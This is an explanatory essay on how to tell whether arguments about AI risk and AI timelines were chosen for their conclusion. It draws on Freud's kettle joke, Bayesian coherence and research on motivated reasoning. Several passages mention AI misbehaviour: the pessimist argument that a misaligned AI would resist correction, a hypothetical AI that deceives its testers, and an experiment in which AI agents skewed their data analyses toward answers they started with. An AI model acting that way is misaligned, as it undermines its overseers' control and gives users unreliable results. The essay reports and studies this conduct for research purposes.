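# Arguments chosen for their conclusion in forecasts of AI risk and AI progress: how to check a case for contradictions

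## What it means to choose arguments by their conclusion

Choosing arguments by their conclusion means deciding what to believe first and then collecting whatever supports it. People who write about the future of artificial intelligence (AI) often accuse one another of this. Some expect a disaster and others expect safety or slow progress, and each side complains that the other's many arguments cannot all be true and have only their conclusion in common. The fault is much older than AI, and people usually illustrate it with a joke about a kettle.

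In *The Interpretation of Dreams* (1900), Sigmund Freud tells a joke about a man whose neighbour accuses him of returning a borrowed kettle damaged. The man replies that he returned it undamaged, that it already had holes when he borrowed it, and that he never borrowed it. Freud remarks that giving three answers only helps the man, since he must go free if any one of them holds up. Freud retells the joke in *Wit and Its Relation to the Unconscious* (1905) and explains what is wrong with the defence. Each answer would work on its own, but each rules out the others, and the man says "and" where he is entitled only to "either—or".

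Each of the man's answers implies a different history of the kettle. If he returned it whole, it had no holes when he took it home, unless he mended it. If it did have holes when he took it home, then he borrowed it. Someone trying to remember what happened would end up with one history, possibly incomplete. This man has three, and the only thing they have in common is that he owes his neighbour nothing, so listeners can tell that he started from that conclusion. They still don't know whether he broke the kettle, because one of his answers may well be true.

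Freud used the joke to describe himself. He had dreamed about Irma, a patient whose pains his treatment had not cured, after a friend named Otto annoyed him with a remark about it. In the dream, the pains were Irma's own fault for not accepting Freud's explanation of them. They were also organic, and so beyond psychological treatment, and they came from her being a widow, from an unsuitable drug that Otto had injected, and from a dirty syringe. Freud saw that these explanations, "which unite in acquitting me, do not agree with one another". Some of them are compatible, since a bad drug and a dirty syringe could both be to blame. But the first two contradict each other, because if Irma could have ended her pains by accepting Freud's explanation, they were not beyond psychological treatment.

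### Arguments, cases and credences

Examining arguments one at a time will not reveal this fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, support another part, the conclusion. The support may be total, so that true premises guarantee a true conclusion, or partial, so that they only make it more likely. Nearly every argument about the future of AI offers partial support. For example, in "AI systems have improved every year for a decade, so they will improve next year", the premise could be true and the conclusion false.

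Someone who gives two reasons for a conclusion has given two arguments. Sanson, in *Argument Analysis*, gives the example of someone who defends eating meat because it belongs to the order of nature and also because it is part of a healthy diet. A *case* is all the arguments that one person or group offers for one conclusion, so the meat-eater's case contains two arguments and the kettle borrower's contains three. The meat-eater's reasons can both be true, but the borrower's three reasons can't all be true, and finding that out requires comparing them.

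Most claims about the future of AI are made with some degree of confidence short of certainty, whether or not the speaker gives a number. A *credence* is the probability a person gives to a claim. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology*, someone who is 80 per cent confident of something has a credence of 0.8 in it. Credences are *coherent* when together they obey the rules of probability. None may fall below zero, and if exactly one of several possibilities must be true, the credences in them must add up to 1. At most one of the borrower's three answers is true, so his credences in them can total at most 1. If he asserts each with a credence of 0.9, they total 2.7. If he had joined the answers with "or", he could have given them credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, which are coherent.

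That describes what is wrong with the kettle borrower's case, but not how he arrived at it. *Directional reasoning* is driven by the wish to reach a particular conclusion, while accurate reasoning aims at the right one. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, argued that people who want to be accurate use the beliefs and methods they consider most appropriate, while people who want a certain answer use the ones most likely to produce it. Even people who want a certain answer need a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and when they cannot build one they often accept the unwelcome conclusion. The kettle borrower's story is funny because he skipped this step. Real cases, on subjects from capital punishment to climate change, are harder to spot because people have put some work into making each argument plausible.

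Someone who cares a great deal about being right may also badly want one particular answer, as Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) point out in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*. They note that psychologists usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the desire for that answer wins. They are less convinced by other researchers' view that more of one desire means less of the other, because people often pursue several goals at once, even contradictory ones. If they are right, a sincere concern for the truth does not protect anyone from directional reasoning.

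A person can prefer a conclusion without wanting what it predicts. Kunda's definition of motivation covers any preference about the conclusion of a piece of reasoning. Hutmacher and colleagues suspect that the influence of such a preference depends mostly on how central the belief is to a person's self-image, though they want more research on this. Someone who has spent ten years warning of an AI disaster has a stake in the conclusion that one is likely, without wanting it to happen. An engineer who builds AI systems has a similar stake in the conclusion that those systems are safe.

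The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce called reasoning of this kind "sham reasoning". In the passage reprinted in Lyceum Institute's *C.S. Peirce on “Sham Reasoning”* (2024), he traces it to questions of conduct. People who follow an argument about how to live wherever it goes may end up somewhere appalling, so they learn to check where a method leads before they adopt it. Peirce thought that morality requires this caution but that it would make science impossible, because a scientist has to commit to an experiment before knowing the result. Forecasts about AI involve both science and conduct. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe is a question of fact, but almost everyone who asks it also wants to know whether to build faster, regulate or stop, and it is tempting to judge the forecast by the policy it supports. Peirce also wrote that once a society breaks into warring bands, each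 man picks his side and "the truth for him is that for which he fights".

### The forecasts and the two camps

A forecast of AI risk gives a probability that AI will cause a stated harm by a stated date, such as "There is a 5 per cent chance that AI causes human extinction before 2100." Many forecasts are incomplete. People use "catastrophe" for extinction, for a permanent loss of human control over events, and for disasters that kill millions but that humanity survives, so two people whose numbers differ tenfold may have different harms in mind. Some forecasts also depend on a condition, such as no government stepping in to slow development, and a reader who ignores the condition will misread the number.

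A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. For example, someone might give even odds that by 2035 an AI system will be able to do any job that a person can do at a computer. A full timeline gives probabilities for many dates, perhaps 10 per cent by 2028 and 80 per cent by 2050, and the single year that people quote is usually the one by which they give even odds. The level of ability matters as much as the year. A person can expect AI to match a good programmer in two years and to run a company unaided in thirty without contradicting themselves.

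Pessimists, in the sense used here, think an AI catastrophe is likely. Their best-known argument starts from the fact that developers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing out their behaviour line by line, so developers cannot simply read off what goals a system has ended up with. A system that was more capable than its makers and had the wrong goals would have a reason to resist correction, and perhaps the means. Competition between companies and between countries leaves little time to fix this problem. Other pessimists worry more about people using AI to do harm, for example by designing a disease.

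Optimists think a catastrophe is unlikely, for different reasons. Some expect AI to stop well short of the abilities it would need to cause one. Others expect very capable systems but think developers will find and repair faults as they appear, as engineers did with aircraft. Still others doubt the developers but trust courts, regulators and rival AI systems to contain the damage. Optimists and pessimists may each expect fast or slow progress. Some optimists have very short timelines and look forward to what will follow, and some pessimists think the danger is decades off.

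### Four situations that look alike

A *camp* is a group of people who share a conclusion about AI, whether or not they share reasons. When people in a camp are accused of saying one thing and then the opposite, the accusation is hard to assess, because they may have made an error of reasoning, changed their minds, or disagreed with each other, or the listener may be confused.

The most obvious error is a strict *contradiction*, in which one person asserts, at one time, two claims that cannot both be true. Suppose an optimist writes in a single essay that AI systems cannot reason at all, and that developers can rely on AI systems to reason about whether newer ones are safe. Or suppose a pessimist writes that tests on today's systems reveal nothing about later ones, and a page later offers such a test as proof of how later ones will behave. In each essay at least one of the claims must be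 false, which is enough to fault the writer's reasoning. It doesn't show why the writer made the error, which could be due to directional reasoning or, for example, haste.

A person who gives one reason in 2015 and an incompatible one in 2025 may have changed their mind, so their position differs from that of someone who gives both reasons at once. Isserow and Klein observe that people often change their moral views over time, and that hypocrisy seems to differ from this in kind. Bayesian epistemology, the theory of how strongly to believe things, makes a similar distinction. Its rule of coherence applies to the credences a person holds at any single time, and another rule covers how credences should change when evidence arrives. Under the second rule, a person sets their credence in every possibility that the new evidence excludes to zero and scales up the rest by the same factor until they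 add up to 1. This rule often requires people to change their minds.

The rule also shows when a change of reasons should make a reader suspicious. Suppose that in 2015 someone was 80 per cent sure that no AI would write working software within ten years. They gave the world a 95 per cent chance of avoiding an AI catastrophe if they were right and a 50 per cent chance if they were wrong, so their overall credence in safety was 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.86. Then AI systems did learn to write working software. Two possibilities remain, software with a catastrophe and software without one, each with a credence of 0.1. Scaling them up gives 0.5 each, so the person's credence in safety should drop from 86 to 50 per cent. If they still say 86 per cent and now cite some other reason, then either the old reason never mattered as much as they said, or they have since learned something else that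 raised their credence again. Switching reasons proves nothing by itself, but it starts to count against them when their conclusion never changes and they cannot say what they learned.

Members of a camp can disagree with one another even when each of them reasons well. *Paradoxes*, a page on the theory of combining many people's judgments into one, gives an example unrelated to AI. A panel of climate experts considers whether carbon dioxide emissions are above a certain threshold, whether emissions above it would cause at least two degrees of warming within two decades, and whether that much warming will occur. The panel splits into three equal groups.

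| | Emissions are above the threshold | If they are, two degrees of warming will come | Two degrees of warming will come |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third of the experts | yes | yes | yes |
| Another third | yes | no | no |
| The remaining third | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Experts can each be consistent even when their majority view is a contradiction that none of them holds. Something similar can happen in a camp that never votes. Suppose one optimist thinks AI will stall, another thinks it will become powerful and easy to control, and a third thinks it will become powerful and hard to control until governments step in. Their combined reasons contradict each other, as in the kettle defence, but each reason comes from a different person. At most one of the three has the right reason, so if a catastrophe never comes, the others will have been right by luck. This is relevant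 to judging the camp, but it doesn't count against any member's reasoning unless that member endorses all three arguments as they come up, which makes them all part of that member's own case.

Sometimes a listener finds a contradiction only by merging the views of different people, and the mistake is then the listener's. Internet users call this the "Goomba fallacy", after a meme about the mushroom-shaped enemies in the Super Mario games. English in Progress' *goomba fallacy explained* describes a reader who sees two opposite opinions in one online community and decides that the community is stupid, without noticing that different people posted them. People seem ready to judge individuals by the words of their group. *Hypocrisy by association* (Effron, Lucas and O'Connor, 2015) reports four experiments in which participants judged employees more harshly for the same misdeed when it went against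 values that their organisation promoted. In three of the experiments, they did so because they saw the employee as a hypocrite. The experiments concerned misconduct at work, so they are only indirect evidence about opinions. An employee has also agreed to work for the organisation, whereas someone who posts a worry about AI hasn't agreed to speak for other worried people.

### Why the reasoning has to stand in for the result

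Choosing arguments by their conclusion wouldn't matter much in most forecasts, because people can check the predictions against what happens. After a few hundred days, a weather forecaster's record shows how good the forecaster is, however odd the reasoning behind the predictions. A forecast of catastrophe by 2100 can't be scored for decades, or ever if the catastrophe is extinction, and there are no earlier cases of the same kind to count. Forecasts of AI timelines are somewhat easier to check, since people can see whether AI has reached the predicted level as the early dates pass, but the later and more important dates remain untested. In the meantime, governments, companies and voters have to act on one forecast or another. They can examine the reasoning now, and a reader doesn't need to be an expert on AI to check whether the claims in a case are consistent with each other.

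The reader starts with one person's case and writes out each premise with a name and date, to avoid attributing different people's claims to one person. Next, the reader looks for claims that cannot all be true and works out whether the person asserts them together or holds them as *alternatives*, each only a possibility with its own probability. If the person has given probabilities, the reader checks whether they are coherent. For each argument, the reader then asks whether the forecast would change if the person gave that argument up. A claim is a *crux* if the person would change their conclusion after changing their mind about it. Finally, the reader puts the other camp's case through the same steps.

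## How a one-sided set of arguments comes about

Some authors make a one-sided case because they chose the conclusion first, and readers tend to assume this whenever every argument supports the same side. But a fair-minded person can also end up with a one-sided case by joining a community that passes on the arguments for one side and forgets the rest. And two honest people can draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence because only one of them trusts its source. Researchers have tried for decades to distinguish these explanations, with mixed success.

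### Reasoning towards a wanted conclusion

In Kunda's account of directional reasoning, bias enters when people look for reasons. People who want a certain conclusion search their memories for beliefs and rules of inference that support it, and they sometimes combine what they find into new beliefs. Each memory may be accurate and each rule sound, so people feel objective. They don't notice that they have recalled only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to.

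Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested how people search their memories by leading some to think that introversion was desirable and others to think that extraversion was. They then asked each person to recall occasions that showed how introverted or extraverted they were. People who had learned to value introversion recalled more occasions when they had been introverted, and recalled them sooner, than the others did.

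Ginossar and Trope studied how people choose rules of reasoning, using a puzzle in which a witness claims that the car in a hit-and-run accident was green. Participants learned how often the witness was right and how common green cars were. Most people ignore how common green cars were, which statisticians call the base rate. But when the experimenters asked participants to answer as the lawyer for the green car company, they used the base rate, and if green cars were rare they gave a much lower probability that the car was green. Kunda points out that the pretend lawyers may simply have thought harder, since the study could not show whether they would have ignored the base rate when it hurt their client.

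People forecasting AI can choose from many rules of reasoning. An optimist can argue that AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity because no technology ever has, then reject an unwelcome historical comparison because AI is unlike anything before it. A pessimist can treat the past decade of AI progress as a guide to the next one, but dismiss past false alarms about new technology because AI has no precedent. Each rule is sometimes reasonable, but readers should be suspicious when the same person switches rules whenever the answer would otherwise be unwelcome.

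Kunda also stressed that people need a plausible justification for their conclusions, which limits how far their wishes can sway them. Klein and Kunda told participants that they would play a history trivia game with a man who had just got a perfect score on a sample of questions. Those who expected him to be their partner thought him better at history than those who expected him to be their opponent. But even those who expected to play against him rated him above average, since they couldn't ignore his score. They discounted the score by judging that the average student was good at such questions and that luck played a large part.

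Kunda suspected that when people already want a particular answer, high stakes could lead them to defend it more thoroughly instead of judging it more carefully, because being wrong would have serious consequences for them. In 1990 Kunda knew of no serious attempt to test this. If it is right, the people who have thought longest about AI risk may also have built the most thorough defences of their mistakes.

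### Arguments that survive in a community

A case can become one-sided even if nobody reasons towards a conclusion they want. Sempere (2023), in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, argues that this can happen through selection in which arguments people discover and pass on, and gives it as one reason for doubting very high estimates of the danger, such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070. Someone who finds the idea of an AI catastrophe absurd will probably not spend years writing careful rebuttals, whereas someone who finds it convincing may make a career of it. After a decade or two, there are many polished arguments for the danger and only a few hasty dismissals of it. Sempere still considers the risk important, but objects to treating it as close to certain.

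*But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* (Noosphere89, 2025), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, quotes the economist Philip Trammell on how such a filter works on an audience. In his account, people who meet an unusual claim listen to a first round of arguments. Those who find these weak leave, and those who find them strong stay to raise objections and hear a second round. How strong an argument seems to a person depends on how good it is and on random error. After a few rounds, most of the people who know the arguments well will be believers, because the others have left.

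For example, suppose that 1,000 people start listening to a case with ten steps, and that each step convinces 80 per cent of the people who hear it, while the rest stop listening. About 134 people will hear the tenth step and about 107 will accept it. So 80 per cent of the people who heard the whole case believe it, but only 11 per cent of those who started do. Each of the 893 who left rejected a step that four out of five listeners accept. Believers can therefore observe that informed people tend to agree with them, and that each sceptic's objection seems wrong to most people who have considered it. Both observations would be accurate whether the conclusion was true or false, so they are weak evidence either way.

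Noosphere89 similarly concludes that outsiders have great difficulty telling whether a small group is right or is wrong because of the filter. A commenter on the post, Raemon, thought this gave too much weight to head counts. Raemon had doubted the arguments for AI risk because a clever person might make a false case sound good. Over four years Raemon became more convinced, partly because the critics' replies seemed to miss the main points. Bad replies are some evidence for a claim, but the filter also produces bad replies, since the people best able to write good ones may have left early.

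The same process can favour optimists. A company that sells AI has more use for an employee who can explain why its systems are safe than for one who keeps finding new dangers, and an engineer who finds the dangers convincing may resign. The remaining staff could each judge every argument fairly and still hear few worrying ones. However, a long list of arguments for one side does not prove that a filter was at work, since people would also produce a long list for a true claim. A reader who suspects a filter can look for the missing arguments, which is easier now that both sides have argued in public for years.

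A newcomer who collects the best argument from each member of a community and defends them all may also end up with a kettle defence, a set of arguments that contradict one another, even though nobody in the community designed it.

### Honest people who end up far apart

Bayes' rule shows how people can disagree without any bias or filter. It gives the credence that a person should have in a claim after learning some evidence:

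P(claim, given the evidence) = P(evidence, given the claim) × P(claim) ÷ P(evidence)

P(claim) is the person's credence before seeing the evidence, which statisticians call the prior. The rule is easier to use with odds. If someone thinks a claim is three times as likely to be true as false, their odds are 3 to 1, which is a credence of 75 per cent. Their new odds are their old odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio above 1 raises their credence and a ratio below 1 lowers it.

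Suppose an AI company publishes a report that its new system has passed every safety test. Before reading it, Maria and Tom each thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the system was safe, or odds of 1 to 1. Maria trusts the company's testers, so she thinks the company would publish such a report 90 per cent of the time if the system were safe and 10 per cent of the time if it were dangerous. Her likelihood ratio is 9, so her odds become 9 to 1 and her probability that the system is safe rises to 90 per cent.

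Tom thinks the company is most eager to publish glowing reports when it has something to hide. He puts the chance of such a report at 60 per cent if the system is safe and 90 per cent if it is dangerous, a ratio of two thirds, so his credence that the system is safe falls to 40 per cent. If the company publishes two more such reports, and both readers treat them as separate pieces of evidence, Maria will be 99.9 per cent sure that the system is safe and Tom 23 per cent sure. They started from the same credence, read the same three reports and had no preferred answer. They differed only in how far they trusted the company, and each may have had good reasons from experience. One of them is badly wrong about the company, but they cannot use Bayes' rule to find out which.

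This possibility makes many experiments on bias hard to interpret. Lord, Ross and Lepper gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Both groups found more fault with the methods of the study that contradicted them. That looks like directional reasoning, but as Kunda noted, the study may just have seemed less plausible given what they already believed. Kunda tried to deal with this problem by giving men and women an article about the dangers of caffeine to women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine believed it less than women who consumed little, but only if it described serious dangers. Among men, who presumably held the same beliefs about caffeine but had nothing to fear from the article, consumption made no such difference.

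Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, reviewed research on why US Democrats and Republicans disagree about climate change. The usual explanation was that Republicans reject the science because it contradicts what they want to believe. Druckman and McGrath found little evidence that could distinguish this from an explanation in which everyone aims at the truth but people trust different sources. They call this an "observational equivalence" problem, meaning both explanations predict the same observations.

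In one experiment they discuss, Bolsen and Druckman showed people a message about the scientific consensus that humans are changing the climate. It raised belief among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about the subject, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. Those Republicans may have dismissed the message because it was unwelcome, or because they already had little confidence in climate scientists. In another, Zhou gave Republicans one of eight messages in favour of government action on climate change. None increased support and three reduced it. Even this result has an innocent explanation like Tom's, because people can reasonably do the opposite of what a speaker recommends if they think the speaker is knowledgeable but has interests opposite to their own.

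Druckman and McGrath claim that directional reasoning is hard to detect, not that it is rare. They also warn against equating honest reasoning with correct beliefs. In a study by van der Linden, a video promoting a climate conspiracy theory shifted the views of liberals and conservatives alike, which suggests that people processed the information even-handedly and became less accurate. Whether someone is reasoning directionally affects what might change their mind. Someone who distrusts a source may respond to the same evidence from a source they trust, but better evidence may not help someone who needs a certain conclusion until that need goes away.

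### Experiments that try to separate wishes from trust

Maria and Tom disagree because they use different likelihood ratios. One way to detect a wish is therefore to give people evidence with a known likelihood ratio. *The Fake News Effect* (Thaler, 2020) used evidence that should not change anyone's mind. Participants in the United States answered factual questions with numbers, such as how many murders and manslaughters there were per million Americans in 2016, at the end of Barack Obama's presidency. For each question, they gave a number that they thought the right answer was equally likely to be above or below. They then read a message that the answer was higher or lower than their guess, and judged whether it came from "True News", which was always right, or "Fake News", which was always wrong.

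Someone who thinks the answer is equally likely to be higher or lower should expect True News and Fake News each to send "higher" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the message gives them no information about its source. If a participant trusts the message more when it suits their party, the extra trust must have another cause.

Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analysed the answers of 987 people who had passed attention and comprehension checks. On political questions, participants rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to come from True News than messages that didn't. The gap was larger for stronger partisans and appeared on eight of the nine political topics. On neutral questions, such as the latitude of the centre of the United States, participants' trust in the messages fell between these two levels. A second experiment a year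 later confirmed the findings. *The Fake News Effect* also considers explanations that don't depend on what participants wanted to believe, one of which is hard to rule out completely. Participants may have made hasty first guesses, then thought again after seeing the message and moved towards what they really believed, which suited their party better. But Thaler found no sign that they spent longer thinking about good news.

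The design gives a clean test by using sources that are always right or always wrong, but few real sources are like that. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, wanted a test that would work with ordinary political information, so they varied its order. Under Bayes' rule, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its own likelihood ratio, so the order makes no difference. But a wish can only distort how people read what comes after it. If learning that their party supports a proposal makes people want to like it, this information should have more effect when it comes before the other arguments than after them.

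In their first study, 1,500 Americans considered six real ballot proposals. For each proposal, they learned which politicians supported and opposed it and read one argument for or against it, in random order. Support was about 12 points higher when a participant's own party endorsed a proposal than when the other party did. Learning the endorsements before reading the argument made no detectable difference, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out an order effect larger than about 1 point. Participants seem to have treated the endorsements as information about whether the proposal was good.

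In the second study, another 1,500 people had to write an argument for or against each of three proposals, with a bonus for persuasive ones. The researchers assigned the sides at random and gave no information about parties. Some participants learned their side before reading four pieces of information about the proposal, and others learned it afterwards. Among those who learned it afterwards, people assigned to argue for a proposal ended up about 7 points more likely to support it than people assigned to argue against it. Learning the side first widened this gap by another 4.7 points. Roughly half of that increase came from participants shifting towards their side as they read.

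Little and Nunnari suggest that activists and politicians, who spend their time arguing, may be more prone than ordinary voters to reason toward a conclusion they favor. Much of the public case for and against AI risk comes from people in a similar position, who debate, write essays and answer critics. The experiment is only a rough guide to them, because its participants argued briefly for a side the researchers picked, while people who argue about AI have usually picked their own side and may have had good reasons for it. It is still a reason to be more careful with a writer's reading of evidence that appeared after the writer became known for a position.

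Both experiments measure what people conclude. Watching every step of the reasoning would show whether someone searches harder when the first answer is unwelcome. That is difficult with people but easier with AI agents, which carry out a task in many steps and leave a record of them. In *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents*, Yang (2026) gave four agents synthetic data to analyse, in 1,800 runs on questions of medicine, election fraud and war. Yang kept the numbers the same and changed the labels. In the medical task, for example, agents had to decide whether an exposure caused throat cancer, and the exposure was labelled as alcohol, labelled as a COVID-19 vaccine or left unnamed. When asked beforehand, all four agents had ranked alcohol as the most likely cause and the vaccine as the least likely.

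In the medical data, the exposure was harmful. A correct analysis showed this, but also adjusting for later doctor's visits and medication hid part of the harm. All four agents ran more commands after reaching the correct analysis when the exposure was a vaccine than when it was alcohol. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged about 4.5 further commands for the vaccine and about 1.1 for alcohol. Yang then made a second dataset in which the exposure was harmless, and the same mistaken adjustment made it look harmful.

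| Share of runs in which the agent preferred the mistaken analysis | Harmful exposure: alcohol | Harmful exposure: vaccine | Harmless exposure: alcohol | Harmless exposure: vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 6% | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 40% | 72% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The second set of data helps to rule out an innocent explanation, that an agent had reasons to think doctor's visits matter more for vaccines than for alcohol. Such an agent should have adjusted for the visits more often under the vaccine label in both sets. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GLM-5.2 made the adjustment more often whenever it led to the answer they had started with. Claude Opus 4.8 showed this pattern strongly in the first set and hardly at all in the second, and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly applied the same rule whatever the result. Yang calls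 the evidence suggestive. The gap between GLM-5.2's rates of finding harm from alcohol and from the vaccine fell from 88 to 54 percentage points when the task explained what to estimate and which variables came after the exposure.

Yang uses "motivated reasoning" to mean selective work that favours a conclusion the agent already considered likely, so the experiment does not show that the agents wanted anything. A person's search can likewise be one-sided because of a strong prior belief, as well as because of wanting the conclusion to be true.

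### Consistent and still motivated

A person who reasons toward a conclusion they prefer can do so without contradicting themselves. Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, gives the example of someone who reads in a newspaper that a politician they like has abused her office. To keep thinking well of her, they have to explain the report, and the easiest explanation is that the newspaper is biased. They never cared about the newspaper, but their opinion of it changes to fit their opinion of the politician. Little calls the first an auxiliary belief and the second a core belief.

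In Little's model, a person chooses the set of conclusions with the highest total score. The score is the logarithm of the probability that an honest application of Bayes' rule would give to that set, plus a bonus for how much the person would like it to be true. In an invented example, an optimist learns that an AI system deceived its testers. The optimist would like the danger to be low, so that conclusion gets a bonus of 1, while conclusions about the quality of the tests get none because the optimist has no preference about them.

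| Conclusions | Honest probability | Logarithm | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danger high, tests sound | 0.50 | −0.69 | 0 | −0.69 |
| Danger high, tests flawed | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0 | −1.90 |
| Danger low, tests flawed | 0.30 | −1.20 | 1 | −0.20 |
| Danger low, tests sound | 0.05 | −3.00 | 1 | −2.00 |

The bonus changes the optimist's conclusion from high danger and sound tests to low danger and flawed tests. A critic would find no contradiction between believing that the danger is low and believing that the tests are flawed. Kunda's limit also appears in the model. If the evidence had given the first row a probability of 0.80 and the third 0.10, the scores would be −0.22 and −1.30, and the optimist would have to accept that the danger is high. The participants in the trivia game behaved much as the model predicts when they accepted that their opponent was good and adjusted their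 opinions about luck and the average student.

Little shows that when credences follow a bell curve, the distortion equals the strength of the wish multiplied by the variance, which measures how uncertain an honest reasoner would still be. Doubling the standard deviation therefore quadruples the distortion from the same wish. Forecasts of what AI will do in thirty years are very uncertain, so a mild preference could move them far.

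The kettle borrower doesn't fit this model, because his three answers together have a probability of zero and no bonus could make up for that. Experiments would have to test whether real people accept such combinations. *Biased Agents, Extreme Beliefs* (2026) describes a different way for a preference to do damage. It compares people who spread their credence over several competing models of a situation with people who adopt whichever one best fits what they have seen. In its theory, a preference changes how the evidence appears to a person. Someone who then keeps only the best-fitting model would have no competing model left to give them doubts.

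### What a text reveals about motive

An essay on AI risk includes its author's conclusion and chosen reasons, but rarely what the author believed before seeing the evidence, how far they trusted each source, or what they read and left out. Without that information, a reader can't do what the experimenters did. A one-sided essay could come from a wish, a filtered set of arguments, or an unusual but honest prior, or its author may have set out to argue one side. Little and Nunnari add that if a wish affects only a person's starting beliefs, and the person handles all later evidence correctly, almost no study design could detect the wish's influence.

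A reader with several texts by one author can do somewhat better by checking whether the author applies the same standards in all of them. Suppose an author dismisses a survey of AI researchers because few of them replied, and a month later relies on another survey with the same response rate whose answer is more convenient. This inconsistency is close to what Yang found in GLM-5.2, and it is a fault whatever caused it. It suggests directional reasoning more strongly than one-sidedness does, but the author may have forgotten the first survey, and even an honest person has some reason to look harder at a surprising result than at an expected one.

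Authors occasionally state their own motives. In *Three biases that made me believe in AI risk*, an essay on a forum for effective altruists, the writer describes having good prospects of wealth, fun, respect and power. The only thing left to desire was "cosmic significance", which working to save humanity from AI seemed to offer, so the writer had a reason to want the danger to be real. By the time of writing, they no longer found the arguments convincing, and someone who has changed sides may not be a reliable witness to why they held their old view. Even if the account is accurate, it explains only why one person believed in the danger, and that belief could still be correct.

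## Do people really hold arguments that contradict each other?

The kettle borrower is a character in a joke, and it is not obvious that many real people argue as he does. Psychologists have looked for such people among opponents of climate science and believers in conspiracy theories. Early reports made such contradictions look common, but later researchers, who counted more carefully and asked people what they meant, found that they are real but much rarer.

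### Claims against climate science

In *The ‘Alice in Wonderland’ mechanics of the rejection of (climate) science*, Lewandowsky, Cook and Lloyd (2016) looked for pairs of claims against climate science that cannot both be true. They counted a pair whether people accepted both claims or only put them forward. They cited a list of more than a hundred such pairs on Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts arguments against climate science, and examined seven they considered representative.

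Opponents of climate science say that the temperature record is too unreliable to show warming, because many thermometers stand near airports or air conditioners. They also say that warming stopped in 1998, which nobody could know without a reliable record. Similarly, they favour low estimates of how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide doubled, around 1.5 degrees, but also point out that the climate changed long before people burned coal, implying that today's warming is natural too. Those ancient changes began with slight variations in sunlight, which could have had such large effects only if the climate is very sensitive to small changes, so anyone who relies on this argument is committed to a high estimate.

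Most of these pairs join claims by different people. Lewandowsky and colleagues cite a news story about the head of the airline Ryanair for the view that nobody can predict the climate, and a newspaper column by Boris Johnson for the view that an ice age is coming. That pair doesn't show that either man contradicted himself. The paper's main analysis treats the whole community "as if it were a single intellectual entity", but a separate table lists nine pairs that each came from one person. Three are from the Australian geologist Ian Plimer, three from the British campaigner Christopher Monckton, two from the blogger Anthony Watts and one from the climate scientist John Christy.

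The plainest example from one author is in the paper's opening quotations, not in the table. Plimer wrote in a single book that "CO2 keeps our planet warm" and that "Temperature and CO2 are not connected". Some of the pairs in the table are weaker. Monckton wrote in 2010 that temperatures had barely changed for almost a decade, and in 2011 that somebody had tampered with a temperature dataset to exaggerate warming. Both could be true, since warming might well have stopped if the data overstate it, and Lewandowsky and colleagues acknowledge this possibility in a footnote to their general discussion of such claims. Monckton also argued that Greenland's ice sheet is in no danger and that Vikings once farmed parts of south-west Greenland, but a few farms in one corner of the island would not have required the ice sheet to collapse. Plimer's two sentences show that one person can put forward contradictory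 claims. They don't show how often this happens, and neither does the table, because the paper doesn't report how many writers Lewandowsky and colleagues searched to find these four.

Lewandowsky and colleagues think that contradictions between different people count against the camp anyway. They point out that scientists also disagree, but debate one another. When some climate scientists thought that warming had slowed in the early 2000s and others thought it hadn't, they published papers against one another. Lewandowsky and colleagues saw no such debate between opponents who think the planet is cooling and opponents who think it is warming naturally. They concluded that the camp's members agree only at a very abstract level, that "something must be wrong" with the science, and that they agree on this because they oppose cuts in emissions. If so, the movement as a whole is engaged in directional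 reasoning.

They did not count disputes inside the camp, so this rests on their impression. Still, the same pattern may be worth looking for in debates about AI. If optimists who expect AI to stall never argue with optimists who expect it to become powerful and easy to control, they may care more about the shared conclusion than about what will happen, or they may just be busy arguing with their opponents.

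Some people may not believe the contradictory things they say. Lewandowsky and colleagues note that most opponents of climate science who predict cooling are unwilling to bet on it, and infer that their public claims differ from what they know. If so, counting contradictions in published claims would overstate how many people hold contradictory beliefs, although a writer who publishes contradictory claims is still responsible for them.

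### Belief in incompatible conspiracy theories

Surveys can get closer to what people believe. *Dead and Alive* (Wood, Douglas and Sutton, 2012) reported on 137 British psychology students who rated conspiracy theories from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Three of the theories gave rival accounts of Princess Diana's death. In one, rogue British secret agents killed her. In another, she died because business enemies of her companion Dodi Fayed's family assassinated him. In the third, she faked her death.

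The researchers calculated the correlation between the ratings for each pair of theories. A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and it is positive when people who rate one theory above average tend to rate the other above average too. All three correlations were positive, although one might expect incompatible theories to have negative ones. The correlation was 0.61 between the rogue agents and the business enemies, 0.25 between the business enemies and the faked death, and 0.15 between the rogue agents and the faked death. The last was too weak to rule out chance by the usual standard.

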